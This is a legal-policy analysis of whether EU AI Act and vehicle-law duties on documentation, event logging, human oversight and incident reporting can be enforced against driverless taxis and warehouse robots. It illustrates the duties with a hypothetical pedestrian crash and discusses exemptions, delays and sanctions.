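# Transparency and accountability duties for high-risk AI, and whether they can be enforced against driverless cars and robots

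## What are these duties, and what makes a duty enforceable?

Transparency and accountability duties for high-risk AI are legal obligations on companies that build or use AI systems capable of serious harm. These companies must document how the system works, log what it does, give users and authorities the information they need, make sure people can oversee it, and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI from 2024, contains the fullest version of these duties. Apart from its bans, its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that can endanger people's health, safety or rights through their use or their safety role in a product. Laws on vehicles and machinery contain similar duties, often under different names.

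An autonomous system is a machine that acts physically without continuous human control, such as a driverless taxi or a mobile warehouse robot. When one injures someone, there may be no driver or machine operator to question. Anyone trying to learn what happened then depends on records that the company designed and mostly holds.

### Five duties and one crash

Suppose a driverless taxi in a European city hits a pedestrian on a crossing and breaks her leg. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) determines most of the records that should exist. It sets the terms on which authorities approve a fully automated vehicle's automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within set conditions. These conditions, such as roads, weather and time of day, are called the system's operational design domain.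 An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), mostly added rules on automated parking and did not change the recording and crash-reporting rules.

Technical documentation is the file on a system's design, testing and risks. The taxi's file has three parts, all of which exist before the crash. The manufacturer submits the first, a brief information document, with its application for approval. The second is a longer package covering the operational design domain, every input the system senses and how each one affects the car's behaviour, and the fallbacks for when something fails. The approval authority must keep this package available for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends. The third part is confidential and contains the hazard analysis and validation results. The manufacturer keeps it for the same period and lets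 the authority's inspectors see it. An official investigating the broken leg could therefore check whether the manufacturer had considered a pedestrian stepping out at a similar crossing, and how it had tested for that.

Event logging records what happened on the day of the crash. The ADS has to record 17 kinds of occurrence, including its own activation, the start of an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision and a system failure. Each entry carries the date, the position, the time to within a second, the software version and, "as appropriate", a reason. After the crash, the log should show whether the system was driving, whether it began to brake or swerve, and when it registered the impact. The record is thin because the list includes no camera images and nothing on how the software classified the pedestrian, and if the car doesn't detect that it has hit someone, there will be no collision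 entry. The manufacturer has to enable the taxi operator to give the data to approval authorities, market surveillance authorities and any other authority the member state designates.

Information duties require telling people enough to use the system properly. Under Recital 72 of the AI Act, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), instructions should cover a system's "characteristics, capabilities and limitations of performance". The taxi's equivalent is an operating manual, written for the owner, the passengers, the taxi operator, any remote staff and the national authorities, but not for the pedestrian. The approval authority gets a copy with the application. If the manual excludes snow and the crash happened in snow, investigators can ask whoever sent the car out why they did so.

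The AI Act's rule on human oversight, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) roughly summarises it, is that a person must be able to understand the system, notice when it is going wrong, and override or stop it. In a driverless taxi, the overseer, if the design includes one, works remotely. The European Commission's regulation allows this "remote intervention operator" to approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes while standing still, or to ask the car to stop safely, but not to drive. Passengers can also request a stop. After a collision, the system may not resume normal operation until its own self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that it is safe. The log records the car's requests to the remote operator and the operator's inputs, so an authority can reconstruct who was asked what, and when.

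A collision while the automated driving system (ADS) is engaged counts as critical if somebody needs medical assistance because of it. The manufacturer must then notify the approval authorities, the market surveillance authorities and the Commission "without delay". It must also report within one month on problems that it has to remedy. The crash is included in an annual report as well, but only as part of a rate per hour or per kilometre. All the authorities that receive these reports may ask for the underlying data.

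### Who was driving, and whose duty it is

Little of this would apply if an ordinary car with good cruise control had hit the same pedestrian. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sets out the usual scale for telling such a car from a driverless one in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The scale runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Level 0 features give warnings or momentary help, such as automatic emergency braking. Level 1 features steer or control speed, and Level 2 features do both at once. At all three levels, the person in the driver's seat is driving, even with feet off the pedals, according to SAE's one-page chart of the scale, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021).

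From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the complete driving task, which makes it an ADS. A Level 3 feature, such as one that drives in traffic jams, can still require the human to take over. A Level 4 feature never does, but it works only within its domain; the chart's example is a local driverless taxi. A Level 5 feature would work everywhere. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* offers a simpler test that is good enough for most purposes: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". It also points out that the levels describe features, not vehicles, so one car can have a Level 2 feature for the motorway and a Level 4 feature for the car park. The first thing to establish after a crash is therefore which feature was on.

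Enforcing a duty also depends on identifying which company owed it. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a provider as the body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is the body that uses the system in its own work. European vehicle rules instead use the terms manufacturer and "transport service operator", which match the Act's terms only roughly. One company may fill all of these roles. Where a software firm, a carmaker and a taxi company share the job, each can blame the others for a missing record. The 2026 amendment limits this a little by making the manufacturer responsible for safety-management arrangements with every organisation involved in developing, building or deploying the system.

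### Before sale and after it

Under European type approval, an authority verifies that a type of vehicle meets the rules before anyone may sell it. American manufacturers instead certify their own vehicles and need no authority's approval, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator, defends self-certification in *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2016) as cheaper and quicker because it avoids lengthy government testing. NHTSA has run its own compliance tests since 1968, but on vehicles that their makers have already certified.

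In the pedestrian's case, a European authority already has a documentation package when the crash happens, while NHTSA has no approval file and has to request documents. California is somewhere between the two. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars, and according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), an applicant needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its stated use.

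Approval in advance can become outdated as manufacturers update the software, sensors wear out, and cities rebuild their streets. Surveillance after sale is supposed to deal with this. Manufacturers report on how their systems perform in service, and a market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products already on the market, can order a correction or a withdrawal. It is doubtful so far how well this works for automated vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) described the safety assessment of vehicles in use as "conceptual, not yet operational". That article introduces a research project that aims to close the gap, so it may overstate the problem, but the reporting duties are only a few years old and few vehicles have yet come under them.

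### Transparent to whom?

Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, cite a survey that found transparency in 73 of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, more often than any other principle. Their paper describes a draft standard, since adopted as IEEE 7001-2021, that tries to make transparency testable. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form that is meaningful to the recipient. Because transparency in this sense depends on who receives the information, the draft grades systems from 0 to 5 separately for each of five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses.

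Three audiences matter most for enforcement, and each wants different information after a crash. The public wants to know how often these taxis hit people and whether to accept them. The regulator wants to know whether the system still performs as it did when it was approved, which requires the design file, the log and fleet-wide figures. The victim wants to know what happened in a few particular seconds, with evidence that a court or insurer will accept.

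A company can satisfy one of these audiences while giving the others nothing. The annual report under the European vehicle rules goes to the approval authority, which shares it with other authorities and the Commission, but the rules do not require anyone to publish it. The victim is in the weakest position. As Winfield and colleagues describe it, lawyers and expert witnesses have to rely on information that certifiers, investigators and users already have. If the regulator never asked for the log, the victim's lawyer has very little to work with. Before the crash, as a bystander, the victim gets even less, because the draft's lowest level for bystanders mainly requires that people can tell the machine is a machine.

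### Five conditions

A duty on paper becomes enforceable against an autonomous system only when five conditions hold together. One failure is enough to defeat it.

1. The duty legally binds this system now. For nearly a decade NHTSA has encouraged developers of automated vehicles to publish safety self-assessments. These are voluntary, and companies have tended to submit high-level narrative descriptions, as the law firm Covington notes in Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). A company that submits nothing has broken no rule. Dates can defeat a duty just as well. The AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026. Until then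 nobody can breach them.

2. The record exists. The taxi's log may overwrite its oldest entries once the memory is full, as long as it respects any retention rules in other laws. The European Commission recommends, without requiring, room for 2,500 timestamps, which it equates with six months of use. That is about 14 a day. A taxi that runs day and night might well produce more, and at 40 a day the memory would fill in two months. Unless somebody copied the data first, the entry for the crash could be gone before the pedestrian has found a lawyer.

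3. Someone with authority can obtain it. The European vehicle rules list who may ask the manufacturer for the data behind its reports: approval authorities, market surveillance authorities and the Commission. A pedestrian with a broken leg is not on the list. For the log itself, the rules leave access to other EU and national law. If the authorities take no interest in her case and no other law gives her a way in, a perfect record does her no good.

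4. A breach can be shown from it. Some duties demand an outcome and others demand care and skill, a distinction that *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) uses to compare British and European rules. Outcomes are easier to check. California requires driverless-car companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and a phone log settles whether they did. Compare the European rule that a manufacturer must show it gave "an acceptable degree of consideration" to safety, which a thick enough file will nearly always appear to satisfy. California's DMV may also revoke a permit over an "unreasonable risk", a term that, as Covington observes, the regulations do not define. The European rules do define it, as a higher overall risk than that of a human-driven vehicle in comparable service. This is better, but it is a claim about rates, and one broken leg cannot prove it.

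5. A sanction follows that is large enough to matter. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, watched a driverless car make an illegal U-turn in front of them and could not write a ticket, because there was no driver to give it to; ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* recounts the episode. The duty was binding, and the officers had seen the breach themselves. Since July 2026 police there can send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which it has to answer within 72 hours. The heavier threats belong to the California DMV, which can now limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather it may drive in, and can also take away its permit. A fine on the scale of an ordinary traffic ticket would hardly trouble a company with a large fleet. Losing a city would.

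## What does the EU AI Act require of a high-risk system?

Most of the AI Act's documentation, logging and reporting duties apply only to high-risk systems, so a company first has to work out whether its system is one. Under the Act's *Article 6*, a system can qualify as high-risk through product law or through a list of sensitive uses.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

Under the product route, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by an EU law listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. A safety component is a part that serves to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure endangers them. Lifts are a fairly clear example, because lift law is on the list and requires outside assessment. AI that keeps the doors from closing on a passenger is high-risk,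 but AI that only sends an empty lift to the busiest floor is not, because it is not a safety component.

The EU made that distinction more precise in July 2026, when it amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, reprints the new provisions on its website about the Act under their common name, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). AI that serves only convenience, efficiency, performance or non-safety quality control is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. According to the preamble, the provider determines whether its system has a safety purpose, which may tempt some providers to mislabel their systems. The failure test limits this, because it does not depend on what the provider intended. A lift-dispatching program that could send the lift off with a passenger half inside is a safety component,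 however the provider describes it.

For products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, the Act's high-risk duties apply directly. Section B now contains the laws on road vehicles and machinery. For those products, the duties bind companies only after lawmakers have written them into the product law.

A system can also be high-risk under Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. Critical infrastructure includes safety components used to manage road traffic. For example, a company might sell a city a camera system that watches a pedestrian crossing and keeps the light red for cars until everyone has crossed. This system is very probably high-risk under Annex III because it is part of the road, not a vehicle,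 and its purpose is to prevent injuries. The company is the provider and the city is the deployer.

A provider can exempt its system from Annex III's high-risk category if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a human has already finished. Systems that profile people can't be exempted. The provider must write down its reasoning, register the system and give the assessment to authorities on request, but it doesn't need anyone's permission.

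The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines explaining these rules by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft in May, and the part titled *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) covers the product route. The law firm Gowling WLG, in *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high risk AI systems*, advised businesses to treat the draft as a roadmap, although even the final version will not be binding unless the EU's Court of Justice affirms it. That advice is now slightly out of date, because the EU changed the definition of a safety component two months after the draft came out.

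### What the provider prepares before sale

The provider's work begins with risk management under *Article 9*. It must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and revisit the analysis as data come in from systems in use. At the crossing, it would have to consider a wheelchair user at dusk, or a child who runs back for a dropped shoe. The provider should design risks out where technically feasible, control those it cannot design out, and inform the city about the rest, with training if necessary. It must also test the system before sale against metrics and probability thresholds fixed in advance, so that it cannot choose the pass mark after seeing the results.

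The Act sets no threshold for acceptable risk, though. It requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", and the provider makes that judgment first.

All of this goes into the technical documentation, which Article 11 requires the provider to complete before sale and keep up to date. The documentation is for national authorities and notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess products. Under Annex IV, the provider must describe the system's general logic, what it optimises for and which trade-offs the designers made. It must also explain where the training data came from and how people selected and labelled them. The file has to cover cybersecurity, expected accuracy, foreseeable unintended outcomes and changes made over the system's life. Test reports must be "dated and signed by the responsible persons", which could matter a great deal to an investigator trying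 to trace a bad test result to somebody who knew about it. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the file for ten years after the system goes on the market, but nobody has to publish it. Smaller companies may fill in a simplified form, which the Commission has to design.

The logging duty in *Article 12* is much less specific. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records must help people spot risks and major modifications, monitor the system after sale and supervise its daily operation. The Act lists particular entries only for remote biometric identification. The European vehicle rules are far more specific. The Act leaves unclear whether the crossing's log must include what the camera detected or only when the lights changed, and a provider could defend either answer.

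*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a demanding reading of Article 12. Developers typically log inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors, but according to the paper, many serious failures arise from how people and AI share a task, through unclear roles, poor delegation, or oversight that nobody exercised. A log of system events would miss these. This is a sensible account of what investigators need, but Article 12 doesn't explicitly require records of these interactions, and a company that kept the usual system log could reasonably argue that it had complied.

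The Act is clearer about how long logs must be kept. Article 19, which the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX reproduces, requires providers to keep logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides differently. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months is short for an injured person who spends the first few months in hospital.

*Article 13* requires instructions for use, written for the deployer. They must state the accuracy the provider measured and the deployer can expect, the circumstances that could lower it, the foreseeable risks, the maintenance schedule, the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. If the camera misses people in heavy rain, the city must be able to learn this from the instructions, but the people on the crossing have no right to a copy.

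The oversight duty in *Article 14* is also mainly a design duty. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, through built-in features, measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Overseers must be able to notice faults, interpret the system's output, override it, stop it in a safe state and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. All of this applies "as appropriate and proportionate". The article specifies no reaction times, so it does not settle whether a person could step in quickly enough to prevent a collision.

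Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout its life. The system must also resist tampering by outsiders and, if it keeps learning after sale, have measures against feedback loops in which biased outputs become new inputs. The Commission must encourage benchmarks but does not set thresholds. An authority would find it hard to prove that 97% accuracy is inappropriate for a crossing. It would have a much easier case if the provider stated 99% in the instructions and the logs showed 90%, so providers' own figures are likely to become the working standard.

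The provider also needs a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for how the company complies. *Article 17* lists the elements, starting with a compliance strategy. They also include an accountability framework that defines the responsibilities of managers and staff, which the German engineering association VDE highlights. The 2026 amendment lets small and medium-sized firms scale these requirements to their size. It also strengthens the duties between companies. A supplier whose model or component goes into a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider what information and technical access it will give. Most free and open-source components are exempt. Authorities can now fine companies that breach this duty, which should make it a little harder for a provider to blame a missing record on a supplier.

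The last step before sale is the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the requirements. For nearly all Annex III systems, including the one at the crossing, the provider does this check itself. Only certain biometric systems may need an outside body to do it. Providers of AI in Section A products follow the procedure in the product law, with the AI requirements added.

### Duties once the system is in use

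Under Article 26, the city must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and monitor the system. If the city has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority. A deployer that uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them it is doing so.

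The Act's more public duties mostly don't apply to the system at the crossing. Public bodies, among others, must assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it, but the law firm Taylor Wessing notes in *Obligations on deployers* that this duty does not cover critical infrastructure uses. Under Article 49, providers must register most Annex III systems in an EU database that is largely open to the public, and public authorities must register their use of them. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers instead, which the Act does not require to be public. AI that is high-risk only through the product route needs no registration. People will therefore be able to look up software that sorts job applications, but possibly not the system at the crossing, and not the one in the lift.

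Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing data on the system's performance, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for this plan, three months before the duties of providers of Annex III systems begin.

Serious incidents go to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. The definition covers death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. An AI system can cause an incident "directly or indirectly", as the definition quoted by the European Commission (2025) in its draft guidance on reporting puts it. Under *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood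 of one, and within these limits:

| Incident | Latest report after the provider or deployer learns of it |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

If the crossing system lets the cars go too early and one of them breaks a pedestrian's leg, the provider has up to 15 days to report the incident. It may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is valuable for software because an engineer trying to help could otherwise overwrite the faulty version the same evening. However, the provider only has to give notice and does not have to wait for consent. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report.

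*EU AI Act unpacked 30*, by the law firm Freshfields, explains that a deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties if it cannot reach the provider, for instance because it gets no answer within 24 hours. However, Annex III providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws report only fundamental-rights breaches under the AI Act and report everything else under those other laws. *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, gives critical infrastructure under the EU's cybersecurity directive as an example. A report of an injury at a crossing might therefore never reach the authority responsible for AI. How much this matters depends on how similar the two sets of rules are.

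Article 86 contains the only duty owed directly to an affected individual. A person may ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must rest on the output of an Annex III system and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected job applicant could use this right, but the pedestrian could not, because the article excludes critical infrastructure. Someone caught in the lift doors could not use it either, because the article also excludes systems that are high-risk only through the product route. Even for the systems it covers, the right concerns the deployer's decisions about people, and a machine hitting somebody is not such a decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already grant the same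 right.

### Who can demand evidence, and what a breach can cost

Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities full access to a provider's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, remotely if necessary. Article 21 also gives them access to the logs that the provider controls. An authority can obtain source code only if it makes a reasoned request, needs the code to assess whether the system complies, and has exhausted other tests and audits or found them insufficient. These conditions protect trade secrets, but meeting them takes time. The delay probably matters little in most cases, because a neural network's source code is less useful for understanding its behaviour than the data and test results are.

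The authorities keep whatever they collect confidential. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documents through the market surveillance authority. Anyone may complain to that authority about a suspected breach, but complainants get no access to the file.

Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaching the main high-risk duties, and up to €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The higher figure applies, except for small and medium-sized companies and, since the amendment, somewhat larger "small mid-caps", which face the lower one. A company with a turnover of €10 billion therefore risks up to €300 million for an unsafe design and up to €100 million for misleading the inspectors about it. The two fines could in principle add up, but a company that believes the truth would expose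 the design still has more to lose by telling the truth than by telling a lie that might work. This gives it a reason to mislead inspectors, in a system that depends on companies' own records.

The 3% ceiling is also limited to the obligations listed in Article 99, which include neither incident reporting nor the right to an explanation. Member states have to set the penalties for those themselves. A national authority may still be able to use Article 99 against a provider without proper incident reporting procedures, since that provider also breaches the quality management duty, which is on the list.

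The amendment closes this gap only for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, which may now fine a company for breaching any applicable provision, listed or not. The Office can also order companies to preserve data, and it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until they comply. These powers cover systems built on a general-purpose AI model from the same company or group, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The legislators excluded systems in the first category that relate to an Annex I product or to critical infrastructure. National authorities will therefore supervise nearly all AI that can physically injure someone.

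### Why the duties have not started

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and a year later for the products covered by Annex I. The amendment delayed the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by a year, to 2 August 2028. The EU says in the preamble that it did this mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready in time. It adds that applying the duties on the original dates would have raised companies' costs more than was justified.

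The delay formally covers only the classification rules, the requirements for systems and the duties of providers and deployers. The articles on incident reports, inspections and explanations are elsewhere in the Act and have applied since August 2026. But they concern high-risk systems, and the article that makes a system high-risk does not apply yet, so on the natural reading nobody has to comply with them until it does.

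The missing standards matter because they would turn vague duties into instructions a company can follow. European standards bodies write these "harmonised standards" at the Commission's request. In *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, the law firm CMS explains that a company complying with such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, but only after the standard has been adopted and cited in the EU's Official Journal. After that, an authority has to show why complying with the standard was not enough.

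The British standards body BSI lists a quality management standard for AI providers, EN 18286, from July 2026. *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (VDE, 2026) describes a newly developed companion standard on risk management, EN 18228. These two standards do not cover logging, accuracy and human oversight, where the Act's wording is vaguest and a standard would help most. The amendment also requires the Commission to request standards that let manufacturers comply with the AI Act and their product law together.

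National authorities are behind schedule. Member states were supposed to designate them by August 2025, and almost a year later the legislators still cited their late designation as a reason for delay. Some are at work, such as AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, which has issued practical advice, including a *Quality management system guideline*, to help companies until the harmonised standards arrive. The amendment also lets notified bodies that already assess products such as lifts or medical devices assess the AI in them, if they have shown relevant competence. These bodies must apply for a separate AI designation by 28 January 2028, about six months before the product duties begin.

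### Types already on the market

Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to systems that go on sale before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The preamble extends this exemption to new units of the same type and model, so a company that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling more without additional obligations as long as the design stays the same. A lift manufacturer that sells one AI door controller in July 2028 could still be selling identical ones in 2040 with no technical file, log or incident report under the AI Act, though lift law would still apply.

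The exemption has no end date for systems sold to private buyers, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The city's crossing is therefore exempt for less than three years.

This rule is hard to apply to a product whose software changes every few weeks. The preamble refers to a design that "remains unchanged" and to a "significant change", and most updates fall between the two. The original Act's preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Future of Life Institute's edition of *Article 12* reproduces the definition of as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A new purpose is easy enough to recognise. The rest of the test works badly for an exempt system,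 which never had a conformity assessment under the Act and never had to comply with its requirements, so there is nothing to compare the update with.

Some cases are still fairly clear. Adding face recognition to a pedestrian detector is surely a significant change, unlike correcting a spelling mistake on the control panel. The ordinary case is harder to classify. A company retrains the detector on new images, and it gets better at detecting wheelchairs but slightly worse at detecting bicycles. Its purpose and most of its code are the same, but it behaves differently on the street. An authority that cares about safety should treat this as significant. The company could reply that the design is the same and only the numbers inside the network have changed, and nothing in the amendment clearly rules out that argument. The amendment also doesn't explain how to count many small updates that together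 amount to a new system.

The exemption may also discourage improvements. A significant change brings in all the duties, including the conformity assessment, so a manufacturer with a mediocre but exempt detector has a reason to leave it alone. Customers, insurers and product liability will give manufacturers reasons to improve their products, and for some products those reasons may be stronger.

Proving that a type has lost its exemption will be difficult too. The authority needs to know when the company sold the first unit, what the software did then and what has changed since. Annex IV would require a record of such changes, but an exempt provider doesn't have to keep an Annex IV file. Unless product law requires a version history, the authority must rely on whatever records the company chose to keep.

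### Was the delay justified?

The delay is well justified for products. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment if it applies harmonised standards. Under the amended Act, a manufacturer with AI in its product keeps this option only if it also applies standards or common specifications (the Commission's substitute for standards) that cover all the AI requirements. If the duties had applied before these were available, a company that had always assessed its own products would have had to find a notified body while member states were still setting up the system for approving those bodies. Where no authority was functioning yet, nobody would have read the files that companies had to produce.

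The case is weaker for Annex III. Most of these providers assess their own systems whether or not standards exist, and Annex IV expressly allows a company with no standard to follow to describe its own solution. Much of what the Act requires, such as recording where the data came from or who signed the test report, needs no standard. The Commission also missed its deadline for the classification guidelines, and it published its guidance on incident reports only as a draft, in September 2025, although the Act required the final version by August. Companies that prepared for 2026 spent money that their slower competitors have saved, and people exposed to the systems go without protection for longer.

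The new dates may not end the problem. They are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, so if the standards are delayed again, legislators will face the same problem they did in 2026. The duties may also be reduced for some products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts (binding rules made under a power in the Act) that specify where Section A product laws already protect people equally well and can therefore apply in place of AI duties. The amendment forbids any reduction in the overall level of protection, but that level will be hard to measure.

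Because existing types are exempt, the postponement gives companies another year or more to put systems on the market that may never come under the duties. Without that effect, a year's delay would have been worth accepting to get standards that work. The legislators could have prevented the permanent exemption by setting a final compliance date for all systems, as they did for those intended for public authorities, which have a final date in 2030.

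## Do general AI laws reach driverless cars and robots?

The EU AI Act does not impose its high-risk duties on driverless cars or, since July 2026, on most robots. Under Article 2(2), only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply to AI that is high-risk because of a Section B product law. The requirements for a technical file (Article 11), logging (Articles 12 and 19), human oversight (Article 14) and incident reporting (Article 73) therefore do not apply, and neither do the fines (Article 99).

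The remaining provisions require very little of manufacturers. Article 6(1) is the classification rule, and Article 60a lets member states permit real-world tests. The rest mainly amend other EU laws, protect types already on the market and require the Commission to review the Act. Articles 57 to 59, on supervised test environments called regulatory sandboxes, apply only once the product law has incorporated the Act's requirements.

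Road vehicles have been in Section B since the Act became law in 2024. Machinery, which includes most robots, was in Section A until the European Union's 2026 amendment moved it to Section B, with effect from 27 July.

Much of the advice written for companies wrongly assumes that any high-risk AI system must meet the AI Act's high-risk duties. Compound Law's *AI in Automotive*, a guide for German carmakers, correctly says that type-approved systems need no separate assessment under the Act, but adds that they "still need to meet the substantive requirements". Automotive IQ's *EU AI Act Explained for Automotive* presents the August 2028 deadline as especially important for the industry and never mentions Article 2(2). Both are right that many AI systems in cars are likely to be high-risk, a view the law firm Squire Patton Boggs shares, but that classification alone does not make the duties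 apply. Taylor Wessing (2025) was closer when it told carmakers to expect separate rules for their sector. The wrong advice could lead an injured pedestrian's lawyer to build a case on duties that nobody owed, a more serious result than the money a carmaker would waste by following it.

### A driverless taxi, step by step

Classification begins with whether a law listed in Annex I covers the product. The amended *Annex I*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes both the EU's type-approval regulation for motor vehicles and its vehicle safety regulation, so the taxi is covered.

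The driving software must also be a safety component. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a lane-assistance system as a safety component even if the provider intends it only to make driving more pleasant, because it could steer the car into something if it malfunctioned. Software that does all the driving meets this condition much more clearly.

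Finally, the product law must require a third-party conformity assessment. The term comes from a different family of product laws and does not fit vehicles exactly, because a carmaker goes to a public approval authority rather than a notified body. Type approval almost certainly still counts, since an authority examines the system before sale. If it did not count, no car could be high-risk under Article 6(1), and listing vehicle law in Section B would have been pointless.

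The taxi's driving system is therefore high-risk. But both vehicle laws are in Section B, so Article 2(2) removes the duties that would normally follow from that classification. The classification rule for products does not itself apply until 2 August 2028.

One odd result is that the AI Act regulates the software that chats with a driverless taxi's passengers more directly than the software that drives. If the taxi has a voice assistant that recommends restaurants, the assistant isn't a safety component, so Article 2(2) does not exempt it. The Act's general rule that people must be told when they are talking to an AI therefore applies to it.

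Under Article 60a of the AI Act, a member state may let companies test Section B products in real conditions to see whether they meet Articles 8 to 15, even though those requirements do not bind these products. A state that allows this must adopt a framework, notify the Commission, and require each company to agree a test plan with the competent authority. The framework must also include most of the safeguards in Article 60, including the duty to report serious incidents under Article 73. A company testing a driverless car under such a framework would therefore have to report a serious crash under the AI Act, but once it sells the same car, only vehicle law requires a report.

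### A warehouse robot, step by step

Machinery law covers a robot that carries shelves around a warehouse and uses cameras and a trained model to stop for people. Stopping for people is plainly a safety function, and the Commission's draft guidelines give nearly the same example, a vision system that detects someone in a robot's work area and triggers a stop.

The assessment condition is harder for robots to meet than for cars. The Machinery Regulation requires a stricter procedure only for the categories in its own Annex I, which include some machines that rely on machine learning for safety. A robot that depends on a trained model to avoid people may well fall into one of these categories. A robot that uses AI only to plan its route, and has a conventional laser scanner that stops it whatever the AI does, is probably not high-risk. For machines in a qualifying category, manufacturers can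 sometimes assess the product themselves by following harmonised standards, but according to the draft guidelines, doing so does not change the classification.

Until July 2026, a robot that met all the conditions was due to come under the AI Act's duties directly. Now neither the robot nor the taxi does, though what replaces those duties is different for each.

The robot almost certainly has Wi-Fi too, and the law on radio equipment is still in Section A. A lawyer could have argued that this brought the robot back under the Act, because radio equipment sometimes needs an outside assessment. A new paragraph, Article 6(1c), largely rules out that argument by excluding assessments that a product needs only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

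### Can the list of sensitive uses bring them back in?

Article 2(2) removes duties only from systems that are high-risk through product law. All the duties still apply to systems that are high-risk because of their use, under Annex III, so they would apply to a car or robot if it qualified that way.

The Annex III entry closest to driverless cars is road traffic, listed under critical infrastructure, but it covers safety components used in managing and operating traffic, and a driverless taxi only drives in it. The Commission's draft guidelines also make this category narrow. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and the organisation using it must be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. On this reading, even a camera system that holds the traffic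 lights at a pedestrian crossing is high-risk only if the city or its road operator has been designated, a condition that is not apparent from the wording of Annex III.

The European Commission also considers some robots not to be high-risk. It gives the example of robots that patrol heating plants on fixed routes, which it says lack a safety function because they can detect a problem but can't do anything about it.

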